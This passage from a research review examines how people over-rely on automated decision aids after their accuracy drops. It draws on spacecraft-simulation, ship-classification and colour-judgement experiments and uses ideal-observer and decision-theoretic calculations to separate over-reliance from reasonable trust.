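If uneventful use makes people careless, the students with 20 correct diagnoses should have made more errors than those with five. Among students who had never seen a failure, those with 20 made half as many errors as those with five. This doesn't support the idea that carelessness built up, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that longer experience protects people either.

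The records of checking don't show much of a build-up either. Among students who had no early failure, trust in the aid rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but they opened about 92% of the necessary readings, with no significant change from block to block. In the first experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues reasonably describe this as learning to check more efficiently.

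Carelessness may take months of routine work to develop, and two hours and 20 diagnoses may have been too little. The researchers themselves raise this difference in time scale. They had also warned the students to check and trained them well, which could have kept the loop from starting. Still, these experiments provide little direct evidence for this part of the model, which is plausible mainly because of its logic and experience outside the laboratory.

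The evidence for the correcting loop is better. In the second experiment, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. This difference was significant, but would not have been if one person in each group had responded differently. Among students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% for the others.

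The early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, and their trust ratings returned to their starting level only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking, however, stayed high for the whole session. So a single failure can affect what people do for longer than it affects what they say about the aid.

However, this experiment does not show how people respond to a lasting drop in accuracy after a long run of successes. The students who met an early failure had not yet seen a long run of successes. For those whose first failure came after a long run, the simulation stopped at that failure, so we can't tell whether they would have checked more from then on.

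Bahner and colleagues came closer to the right order when they tested faults that the aid did not report. In training, one group of students used an aid that detected every fault. Later, after correctly reporting nine faults, the aid missed one, and 80% of the group missed it too. When the aid missed another fault, three faults later, only 22% of them missed it. In a second group, whose aid had already missed two faults in training, about 18% missed the fault each time. One failure was apparently enough to bring the first group almost level with the second. Each group had only about ten people, but the improvement is large.

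### A lesson about one function

Students whose aid had missed faults during training looked at the readings more often when no alarm was on, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the other students. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and were just as likely to follow the wrong one.

An earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, found the reverse. Students who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm. Together, the two results suggest that people form separate opinions of an aid's alarms and its advice.

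That is sensible if only one function has a fault, but a disadvantage if a single cause has damaged both. For instance, a broken sensor could make an aid miss some problems and misdiagnose others, and a user who noticed the problems the aid had missed might still accept its diagnoses.

It also complicates the idea of a single complacency potential. Students who checked diagnoses poorly were not noticeably worse at watching for missed faults, and those who made one type of error were no more likely to make the other. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. This fits poorly with a model that treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, though 23 people are too few to rule out a modest link between the errors. Both positions can hold if both errors involve attention but a person can be attentive to one function and inattentive to another.

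### What the model predicts for a lasting drop

The aids in these experiments failed one to three times, and the researchers did not test a lasting drop in accuracy. The predictions that follow are inferences from the model.

First, people should be most likely to miss errors just after the drop, and more so if the aid had been accurate for a long time. Molloy and Parasuraman found that people missed a single failure more often late in a session than early, which fits this prediction but could also be due to tiredness. The comparison between five and 20 correct diagnoses does not fit the prediction.

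Second, we would expect people to correct their reliance only if they notice errors. Suppose an aid's errors have no visible consequences, so the user can discover them only by checking and has a fixed chance *c* of catching each one. On average, the user will accept (1 − *c*)/*c* errors before catching the first. If the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the user will catch the first error after about 1/(*c* × *e*) cases.

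| Chance of catching each error | Errors accepted before the first catch | Cases until the first catch, if the aid is right 70% of the time | Cases until the first catch, if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 4 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 67 | 400 |

A user who rarely checks the aid will accept 19 errors on average before finding one, whether the aid has become slightly worse or much worse. A larger drop in accuracy only makes those 19 errors come sooner. Checking less therefore delays the discovery that would lead the user to check more, and a modest drop can go unnoticed for a very long time.

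The true delay could be longer, because the calculation assumes that *c* stays the same. In the model, *c* should fall, because an error that nobody notices feels like another success. The user could therefore become more confident in the aid while it is getting worse. A user who does catch an error may also take it for a one-off.

Many errors, however, have consequences that people notice without checking. In the spacecraft simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, and an unreported fault eventually pushed the readings far out of range. In the 1993 engine simulation, a missed malfunction had no visible consequences. The model predicts quick learning in the first case and slow learning in the second, which is roughly what happened. The spacecraft students improved greatly after one missed fault, while people using an engine monitor of constant reliability went on missing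 most of its failures. The tasks also differed in other ways, so these results are consistent with the model but don't properly test it.

### Limits and later tests

The 2010 model is a diagram of causes without numbers, so it doesn't show how many uneventful days it takes to make someone careless, how much one failure offsets those days, or how heavy the workload has to be. Almost any pattern of results can therefore be explained afterward by saying that the first loop was stronger if users became careless, or the second if they stayed alert. Later researchers have built numerical models of how trust changes, whose predictions can be precise enough to be proven wrong.

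The model also applies only to people who could have checked the aid. A driver in an unfamiliar city with no map or road signs has nothing to compare the satellite navigation with, so if the driver follows a wrong direction, lack of attention is not the reason. The same goes for someone who has the right information but lacks the skill to interpret it. As aids take on tasks that their users can't do themselves, more cases will fall outside the model.

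Another weak point is the link from trust to monitoring. In 2010 there was little evidence for the natural assumption that people check less because they trust more. The second spacecraft experiment weakened the case further, since students did not check less as their trust recovered after a failure.

It is also unclear how much a person's general attitudes matter. *The effect of complacency potential on human operators' monitoring behavior in aviation* (2011) found no effect of technology-related complacency, although people's tolerance of ambiguity did affect how they controlled the system manually. One null result doesn't rule out that some people are more prone to complacency than others, but it suggests caution about trying to identify them in advance.

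Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the two kinds of failure more directly. People used an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses far more. People who got no advice took longer and were only somewhat less accurate.

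The attentional account can explain this without assuming that wrong advice distorts people's judgement, although that is possible. People who get no advice can see that they have to work out the answer themselves, so they look at the evidence. Wrong advice looks just like the correct advice that came before it, so it gives them no reason to check. An aid that becomes less accurate but keeps giving advice is more like the second case. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less certain, which would give users a reason to check at those times.

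The aids in these experiments made simple, scripted mistakes. It is less certain whether the same account holds for modern AI systems, and Romeo and Conti (2025) noted in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in workplaces that use them was still limited. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) extends the attentional account to the machine. It argues that an AI model given a narrow task can leave out a danger it would otherwise have reported, and that a user who relies on the model is then unlikely to find the danger independently. For example, a model asked only about a fracture might not mention a suspicious mass on the same scan, and the doctor might not look for one.

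This is an argument rather than an experimental finding about how users respond, but the mammogram study suggests how the two failures could combine. The detection tool tended to miss cancers that people also find hard to see, so its misses were concentrated where readers most needed help. Its failure to flag these cancers seems to have made readers even less likely to recall those women.

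## How can a study tell over-reliance from reasonable trust?

A doctor who only glances at a scan after software has found nothing may be careless, or may be sensibly saving time for scans that need it more. A missed tumour alone doesn't show which. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers can call a person complacent only after working out how often that person ought to look and showing that they looked less. People with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, and they should look least often at whatever is least likely to need them. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures, especially on a machine that hardly ever fails.

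### When checking is worth the effort

Suppose checking an aid's answer takes one minute and always reveals any error, and a missed error takes 50 minutes to fix. If the aid is wrong 1% of the time, checking 100 answers takes 100 minutes and saves 50, so it is better not to check. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, the same checking saves 500 minutes. The break-even error rate is the time needed to check an answer divided by the time needed to fix a missed error, which here is 1/50, or 2%.

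A person who sensibly left the aid unchecked when its error rate was 1% would miss all of its errors, and an experimenter who counted only missed errors would judge this person completely complacent. If the error rate then rose to 10%, the same habit would waste 400 minutes in every 100 answers, but someone who never checks can't detect the rise. So if an aid's error rate might change, it is worth making a few checks that would not be worth the time if the rate were sure to stay at 1%.

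Comparing people who have an aid with people who don't does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic controllers were more likely to miss a conflict when they had an aid that failed to detect it than when they had no aid, but Moray and Inagaki would expect the same of a controller who divided their attention perfectly.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey answered that researchers can state a standard in advance and measure people against it. Many students in the spacecraft simulation clearly fell short of the researchers' standard, which was to open every necessary reading. Whether they checked less than they should have depends on how much time it was worth spending to avoid a wrong repair, which nobody specified. In the 2008 experiment, the aid gave 12 diagnoses, one of them wrong. If a full check took 30 seconds,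 checking all 12 would take six minutes, which would be worthwhile only if avoiding one wrong repair mattered more than the time spent. It obviously would on a real spacecraft, but a student in a simulation, who also had to record carbon dioxide levels, could reasonably disagree.

The differences between students are harder to explain as reasonable trust. They all had the same kind of aid and the same other tasks, yet those who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened nearly twice as many of the readings as those who followed it. Unless the students differed a lot in speed, or in how much they cared about the other tasks, the two groups can't both have done the best amount of checking.

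*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, worked out the best strategy, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently, which suggests that they were doing something wrong. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should build up.

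In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which is surprising given the example above. Different penalties could give a different answer. A standard that includes a penalty for checking is fairer than one that demands complete checking, but researchers then have to choose the penalties, and critics can dispute their choice.

### The "folk model" dispute

Some critics object to the concept of complacency altogether. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They made three charges against such models:

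- They swap one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure.
- No evidence could prove them false.
- People readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

Dekker and Hollnagel suggested that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, applied a warning by the psychologist John Flach to Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which complacency leads to a loss of situation awareness. Flach had warned that such models are circular: we say that operators lost awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness.

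He also worried about the consequences for operators. He described a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. He pointed out that anyone can find, in hindsight, something the operator didn't know. Moray and Inagaki had a similar concern. They wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

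In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the earlier criticism by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust as scientific concepts. They pointed to many experiments that measured them through behaviour, physiology and self-reports. They argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, so a researcher need not infer a loss of awareness from a bad result, and that evidence can count against claims about them.

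The argument continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) says that this reply "thoroughly debunked" the critique of situation awareness, and accuses two critics who cited that critique in 2024 of cherry-picking. Even if that is right about situation awareness, it does not settle the case of complacency, because researchers may be able to measure trust and awareness well without knowing how often a person should check.

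The circularity objection does not hold for the best of the spacecraft experiments, because the researchers measured checking, awareness and error separately and found that the three did not always occur together.

The criticism that the model cannot be disproved is partly right, because the model makes no numerical predictions. Students were no more careless after 20 correct diagnoses from the aid than after five, but the model's defenders could still say that 20 were too few.

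The critics' case is strongest for accident reports, because usually nobody has recorded how the operators behaved before things went wrong. The NTSB's report on the Royal Majesty is useful because it records which receiver the officers neglected and what range they had set on the radar, and the word "overreliance" adds little to those details.

In a 2012 conference paper described by Aerossurance, the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking about risk instead. One person skips a precaution because they don't see the danger, and another sees it but thinks it small enough to accept. Similarly, one user of a decision aid may not know that it has become less accurate, while another knows but thinks checking is too much trouble. A study can tell these users apart by asking how accurate they think the aid is.

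### When to follow the aid

For some tasks it is possible to calculate the best policy exactly. Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a suitcase contains a banned item. A person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the aid is right with probability *a*. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are also independent, the probability that it is the aid is:

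*a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*))

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the aid 90%. In 100 cases, only the aid will be right in about 27 and only the person in about 7. The aid is therefore right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%, so the person should follow it every time. If the aid's accuracy falls to 50%, only the aid will be right in 15 cases and only the person in 35. The aid is then right in 30% of disagreements, so the person should ignore it. Someone who keeps following it will be right 50% of the time instead of 70%.

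When there are two possible answers and the person and the aid disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if its accuracy, *a*, is greater than the person's accuracy without it, *h*. This holds even if their errors aren't independent, although the exact percentages change. So to establish over-reliance, a study has to measure how well people do without the aid as well as how accurate the aid is.

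Counting the wrong answers a person accepts can be a misleading way to measure over-reliance. When the aid is 90% accurate, a person who follows the best policy accepts all ten of its wrong answers in every 100 cases, but many studies would call this over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this usage leads to contradictions. People with an AI aid often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which seems to mean that they rely on it too much.

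Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. Guo and colleagues treat the ability to tell good advice from bad as a separate matter.

An example shows why the separation helps. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, while a person is right 90% of the time on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The best policy is to trust oneself on easy cases and the aid on hard ones, which gives the right answer 85% of the time and means siding with the aid in about 66% of disagreements. Someone who sides with the aid just as often, but in disagreements chosen at random, relies on it the right amount overall but is right only 77% of the time, which is worse than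 the aid alone.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a person with a wrong idea of the AI's accuracy may need to see its record, while someone who knows its accuracy but still chooses badly may need a reason to think harder about each case. They also measure mistakes by how much each one worsens the results. By this measure, if the person and the aid are equally accurate and neither can tell when the other is wrong, it makes no difference whether the person follows the aid or their own judgment.

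People often use good aids too little, and so fall well short of the best policy. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people judged whether a signal was present with help from an aid that gave a yes-or-no judgement and a level of certainty. An unbiased aid with the same sensitivity would be right about 93% of the time if signals were present in half the cases. Even so, people using the aid did about as well as the least efficient strategies the researchers considered would predict, and pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better than a person and the aid did. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's performance, but earlier studies of such aids had found performance well below the best possible.

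When an aid's accuracy falls, a person can go from relying on it too little to relying on it too much without changing their behavior. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone and sides with the aid in a random 60% of disagreements. When the aid is 90% accurate, they will be right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points less than if they always sided with it. When the aid's accuracy falls to 50%, they will be right 58% of the time, 12 points less than if they always ignored it.

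### The 70% rule

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of 20 studies of imperfect aids. They found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without one when it was less than about 70% reliable.

The figure matches the turning point in the suitcase example only because the example assumed a person who is right 70% of the time. An expert who is right 95% of the time should override an aid that is right 85% of the time, unless they can tell which cases it handles better. Someone who is guessing between two answers would gain from an aid that is right 60% of the time.

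The rule also describes what people do, not what they should do. People can ignore a bad aid, so even a very inaccurate one need not make them worse off, apart from the time and attention it takes up. If people with an aid that is 60% accurate do worse than people without one, they probably followed it too often or were distracted by it. The 70% figure is a useful warning to designers, but researchers can't use it to decide whether a particular person is over-relying.

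### How much delay is reasonable

A person whose aid has just become less accurate cannot know it yet. To judge whether they are slow to react, we need to know how quickly an ideal observer could react.

Suppose the person learns after each case whether the aid was right, and wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%. An error is five times as likely from a 50% aid as from a 90% aid (0.5 against 0.1), so each error multiplies the evidence for a drop by 5. Each correct answer multiplies it by 0.56, because the worse aid is less likely to give one (0.5 against 0.9). If the evidence starts at 1 and the aid is wrong, right, wrong, right and wrong, the values after each case are 5, 2.8, 13.9, 7.7 and 38.6.

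Evidence of 20 to 1 that the aid's accuracy has fallen is a fairly demanding standard, since an aid that was still 90% accurate would reach it by chance in at most one run in 20. The evidence from successive cases multiplies, so its logarithms add. After the drop from 90% to 50%, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.51 per case, so it takes about 6 cases to reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20. After a drop from 90% to 80%, it grows by an average of only 0.044 per case, so it takes about 67 cases.

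These waits are approximate and slightly too short, because the last error usually takes the evidence past 20 rather than exactly to it. For the drop to 50%, the true average is about 7 cases. The wait also varies widely by chance. A quarter of observers would reach 20 after two cases, and about 5% would need more than 17.

A person who learns whether the aid was right in only one case in ten, chosen at random, has to wait ten times as long. The table gives the waits for three drops in accuracy from 90%, along with the best policy for someone who is right 70% of the time without the aid.

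| New accuracy | Aid is right in a disagreement | Best policy | Cases to reach 20 to 1, with feedback on all | Cases to reach 20 to 1, with one in ten checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | Follow the aid | 67 | 670 |
| 65% | 44% | Trust oneself | 13 | 130 |
| 50% | 30% | Trust oneself | 6 | 60 |

The drop to 80% takes longest to detect, but this person should still follow the aid because it remains more accurate than they are. If the aid drops to 50% and they get full feedback, they make only about one extra error during the 6 cases before they could reasonably have known. If only one case in ten is checked, they make about 12 extra errors before that point. A small drop is more of a problem for a skilled person. Someone who is right 85% of the time should stop following an aid that has fallen from 90% to 80%, but would need dozens of cases to detect the fall.

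Even evidence of 20 to 1 may not convince a reasonable person. If they initially put the chance of a drop at 1%, this evidence raises it only to about 17%. To reach an even chance, they would need evidence of 99 to 1, which takes about 9 cases if accuracy drops to 50% and just over 100 if it drops to 80%. A long record of good service is a reason to think a drop unlikely, so people can reasonably take longer to conclude that one has happened. Real users also have a harder task than this observer, who knows exactly what size of drop to look for and starts counting when it happens.

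None of this excuses the officers of the Royal Majesty. Their aid became so inaccurate that one clear error would have been almost conclusive evidence that it was unreliable, and a single careful comparison with the Loran-C near the coast would probably have revealed one.

### Choosing how accuracy changes

Researchers have used several patterns of failure, and they answer different questions.

| Pattern | What it can show | What it can't show |
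|---|---|---|
| Single failure | Whether people catch an unexpected error after a run of correct advice | Whether they would adjust if errors continued |
| Step drop (accuracy falls at once and stays low) | How long people take to adjust, and how much they rely on the aid in the end | How they would handle a slow decline |
| Gradual decline | Whether people notice when no one moment marks the change | A simple reaction time, since there is no clear point to count from |
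| Temporary drop | Whether people cut their reliance, and whether they restore it afterwards | What they would have done if the drop had lasted |
| Alternation between high and low accuracy | Whether people can track repeated changes, or stay watchful throughout | How they respond to a drop after long stability |
| Familiar against unfamiliar cases | Whether people rely less on the aid where it is weaker | How they respond over time to a general drop |

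The step drop comes closest to the Royal Majesty's situation and makes it easiest to compare participants with an ideal observer. But researchers have to keep recording long enough after the drop for participants to have reason to distrust the aid. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% and the experiment ends five cases later, participants who still follow the aid may be acting reasonably. If accuracy falls only to 80%, even 50 cases may be too few.

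Studies also need to report how reliance changes over time, because an average can hide it. Suppose two people each disagree with the aid 20 times after its accuracy drops. One follows it the first ten times and then never again, while the other follows it every other time throughout. Both have followed it in half of the disagreements, but only the first person shows any sign of having learned.

When an aid's accuracy declines gradually, a study should start counting over-reliance when the aid becomes less accurate than the person using it. If accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% over 200 cases, it reaches 70% at about the hundredth. A person who is right 70% of the time without the aid should go on following it until then, so a researcher who counts every acceptance since the start of the decline will overstate their over-reliance.

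An inattentive person can appear well calibrated if an aid's accuracy drops only temporarily. Someone who never changes how much they rely on the aid will be badly calibrated while its accuracy is low and well calibrated again once it recovers, so measurements taken only before and after the drop would miss the problem.

Cases that are unfamiliar to the software pose a difficulty because they may be unfamiliar to the person too. If a new type of scan lowers the software's accuracy from 90% to 60% and the doctor's from 70% to 55%, the doctor should still follow the software when the two disagree, if they know nothing else about the case.

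### Choosing what to measure

How often people accept wrong advice is the measure closest to actual harm, but people might have made the same mistakes alone. In the suitcase example with the aid that is 90% accurate, the person would have given the same wrong answer on three of the aid's ten errors even without its advice. Researchers therefore need to know what people would have answered without the advice.

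A study can ask participants for their own answer before showing them the aid's advice. They then give a final answer, and the researcher counts how often they switch when the aid disagrees with them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 had used a multi-step procedure like this. The review left out studies that had counted only agreement or switching, because those counts don't show whether the advice was right.

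However, asking people to answer before they see the advice may underestimate automation bias in settings where the advice is on the screen from the start, because they have already searched for information when the advice appears. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, so the results may not apply to people who do the task for a living.

Records of when users check the aid, such as their clicks to reveal hidden readings, let a researcher see a change in behaviour before it leads to an error. These records are useful only if users have something to check and the researcher has a standard for how much checking is enough. Hiding readings behind clicks also makes checking take more effort than it would on an ordinary display.

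Eye-tracking avoids this problem because it records where people look on an ordinary screen, when and for how long. It can show that someone has stopped looking at a gauge while the aid is still working well. But it can't show that they took in what they looked at, and they may notice a moving pointer from the corner of their eye.

Researchers can compare participants' estimates of an aid's accuracy with the truth, and with what an ideal observer would conclude from the same cases. But a question about overall accuracy may not reveal whether participants noticed a drop. After 100 cases at 90% and 20 at 50%, the aid has been right 83% of the time, so a participant who noticed the drop could still correctly answer "83%". A better question is how many of the next ten answers will be right. Asking may also prompt people to think about the aid's accuracy when they otherwise wouldn't, and they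 may not act on their answer. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Trust ratings are quick to collect and can show whether trust is rising or falling. But there is no correct rating for an aid that is 80% accurate, so a rating can't be too high in the way that an estimate of the aid's accuracy can. Ratings are also a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Slides on the National Academies website give two further reasons: people may ignore automation they trust because they enjoy doing the task themselves, or use automation they distrust because their employer requires it.

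To find out why people keep following an aid that has become less accurate, a study can ask them how accurate they think it is and how often they would be right without it. If they still think it is 90% accurate after it has fallen to 50%, they haven't noticed the drop. If they know it is 50% accurate and follow it anyway, they may think they would do even worse alone, or they may want to save effort. Their estimates of their own accuracy can help distinguish these two explanations.

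### Comparison groups and conditions

An experiment on a drop in an aid's accuracy needs a comparison group whose aid had the lower accuracy from the start. Suppose that, well after a fall from 90% to 50%, people side with the aid in 60% of disagreements. That is too often if they are right more often than the aid. If the comparison group also sides with its aid 60% of the time, the aid's earlier accuracy isn't the cause, and people follow poor aids in general. If the comparison group does so only 35% of the time, the difference of 25 percentage points is probably due to the aid's earlier accuracy.

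A group with no aid shows how well people do the task alone, which determines when following the aid is the best policy. It also shows whether people improve or tire during the session, either of which could explain a change in reliance halfway through.

The cases before and after the aid's accuracy drops should be equally difficult. Researchers can arrange this by giving different people the same cases in different orders and changing only the aid's advice. The aid's scripted errors then fall on easy and hard cases alike, but real aids often fail on cases that people also find hard. The errors may therefore be easier to catch in the experiment than in practice.

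Finally, researchers need to control and report what participants learn about the aid's errors and when. Someone who learns the right answer after every case has much less excuse for following a worse aid than someone who never does. Even without feedback, people have some evidence that the aid has become worse, because they disagree with it more often. In the suitcase example, the share of disagreements rises from 34% to 50% when the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. If accuracy falls only to 80%, the share rises to 38%, which hardly anyone would notice.

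## What do people do when an aid's accuracy falls during use?

In an early experiment, published in 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated juice pasteurising plant in which a pump sometimes developed a fault. Participants' trust in the system fell when a fault appeared and took time to recover. Later researchers have also asked people how accurate they think an aid is, and recorded whether they follow its advice. After a drop in accuracy, people sometimes don't adjust at all, sometimes adjust slowly or only partway, and sometimes go on distrusting the aid after it has recovered. The measures often differ, and the same people can show one of these patterns in their ratings and another in their behaviour.

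### Sudden drops with full feedback

Jack Hutchinson and colleagues at the University of Western Australia ran three experiments in which an aid's accuracy changed without warning. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and reanalyses the data. The 260 student participants used a set of rules to sort ships on a sea chart into six types, such as cargo vessel. For each ship, they gave their own answer and rated how likely it was to be right. They then saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The computer then showed them the correct answer, and on the same screen they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

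The aid's accuracy followed a different pattern in each experiment:

- It started at 90% for one group and 60% for another. After 40 decisions it changed to 75% for both groups and stayed there for 80 more.
- It alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. One group started with the higher accuracy and another with the lower, while a comparison group had 75% throughout.
- It stayed at 90% for 40 decisions, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The researchers told these students at the start that the aid had been 90% accurate in the past.

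After the aid's accuracy changed, the students' estimates of it moved in the right direction on average, but they lagged behind and did not fully catch up.

Some lag is reasonable. With the same feedback, an ideal observer waiting for evidence of 20 to 1 would need roughly this many decisions to recognise each drop:

| Drop in accuracy | Decisions at the lower accuracy | Decisions an ideal observer would need |
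|---|---|---|
| 90% to 75% | 80 | 32 |
| 95% to 55% | 40 | 4 |
| 90% to 70% | 40 | 19 |
| 90% to 50% | 40 | 6 |
| 90% to 30% | 40 | 3 |

In every case the students had more than twice as many decisions as this observer would need, so a lack of evidence can explain only part of the delay.

Inattention, the main cause in Parasuraman and Manzey's account, doesn't seem to fully explain the students' slow adjustment either. They had one task, and the computer showed them every error, so they should have adjusted quickly if attention were the only obstacle. People probably also have trouble estimating an aid's accuracy from a run of right and wrong answers.

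The students gave a lot of weight to the aid's latest answer, so even after its accuracy fell to 50%, each right answer would have pushed their estimates back up. The estimate slider also started at 50% each time, which may have pulled their answers towards the middle of the scale. Strickland and colleagues fitted models of learning to the estimates and found that people learned in quite different ways, so the average may combine students who adjusted at once with others who hardly adjusted.

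The aid had performed well for only 40 decisions before each drop in accuracy, so these experiments can't show how much more slowly people adjust after years of reliable performance, as on the Royal Majesty.

### Whether the students took the advice

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, found that students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought the aid was more accurate than they were themselves. This finding comes from the two experiments with the larger swings in the aid's reliability.

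This sensible rule gives bad results when the student's estimate of the aid's accuracy is out of date. For example, suppose a student is right 65% of the time alone, and the aid's accuracy has just fallen from 90% to 50%. If the student has lowered their estimate only to 75%, they will keep following the aid under this rule and be right 50% of the time instead of 65%. A student can therefore lower their estimate and still over-rely on the aid.

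Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low accuracy, the students' estimates and their acceptance of the advice moved apart.

### A gradual decline

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested a slower change. Participants looked at pictures of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, and decided which colour there was more of. An aid recommended an answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another, changing by 10 percentage points after every 50 pictures.

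In the laboratory's first experiment of this kind, 98 people used an aid that became either more or less accurate, and they never found out which answers were right. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust fell in both groups. Since it fell even when the aid was improving, at least part of the fall probably had nothing to do with accuracy. The fall in the declining group therefore doesn't show that people noticed the aid getting worse.

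Holland and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people and measured reliance directly, by counting how often participants switched from their own first answer when the aid disagreed. Trust stayed level in both groups, but switching fell by about 3 percentage points per block in the group whose aid became less accurate and rose by about 2 in the group whose aid improved. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the groups was. In the declining group, the trend adds up to a fall of about 15 points in switching, while the aid's accuracy fell by 50.

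Both groups used an aid that was 50% accurate, one at the start of the session and the other at the end. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched overall. If their average switching rates were the same, the two trends imply that the rates were within about 3 points of each other when the aid was 50% accurate. Earlier perfect advice doesn't seem to have made people follow a useless aid more often, although the group that used the useless aid at the end had also had more practice at the task.

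Nobody told the participants which answers were right, so their switching may have followed the aid's accuracy because they went by how often it disagreed with them. But their switching could also have fallen without any change in their opinion of the aid.

Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone. When the aid disagrees with them, they switch to its answer 45% of the time if their own answer was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong, because a wrong answer felt more like a guess. If the aid is perfect, they are wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 60% of them. If the aid is right half the time, they are right in 70% of disagreements, so they switch in about 50%. Their switching falls by about 10 points even though they treat the aid exactly as before. This explanation requires people to have some sense of when they are right, and Holland and colleagues doubt that their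 participants did.

Trust may have failed to follow accuracy because participants got no feedback, so Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 new participants the right answer after every picture. Holland and Neyedli expected trust to follow the aid's accuracy, but it again stayed level in both groups. People whose aid had started out perfect reported more trust throughout. By the last 50 pictures, their aid was no better than chance and the other group's was always right, yet they apparently still trusted their aid more than the other group trusted theirs.

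This is the clearest example of people failing to adjust their trust, but there is reason for some caution about the analysis. The comparison between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, far more than a comparison of 80 people would normally have, which suggests the researchers counted each person's six blocks as separate observations. That can exaggerate a difference between groups and hide gradual changes within a person.

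Holland and Neyedli did not measure how often people switched to the aid's answer. They saw that people's answers got worse as the aid did, and inferred that people were still relying on it. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show whether people relied on the aid less than before. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements will be right 85% of the time with a perfect aid and 60% of the time with one that is right half the time. Their accuracy falls with the aid's even though their reliance stays the same.

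### Asking people to watch for a drop

People are much better at noticing a decline when told to look for one. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people each used an aid to inspect phone screens for scratches in 12 separate scenarios. They first learned the aid's accuracy from at least 60 screens. Over the next 100 screens, they checked each of the aid's answers and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its accuracy had fallen permanently. The aid's accuracy started at 75% or 90% and either stayed there or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning.

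The equation that Tan and colleagues fitted to the results gives these chances that a typical participant had reported a drop:

| Actual drop | From 75%, within 40 screens | From 75%, within 100 screens | From 90%, within 40 screens | From 90%, within 100 screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 31% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 points | 21% | 68% | 13% | 55% |
| 10 points | 49% | 91% | 53% | 94% |

About half of participants would report a fall in the aid's accuracy from 90% to 80% within 40 screens. The ideal observer would need about 67 screens, so people were reporting on weaker evidence than 20 to 1. Reporting this early led to false reports, especially when the aid's accuracy started at 75%.

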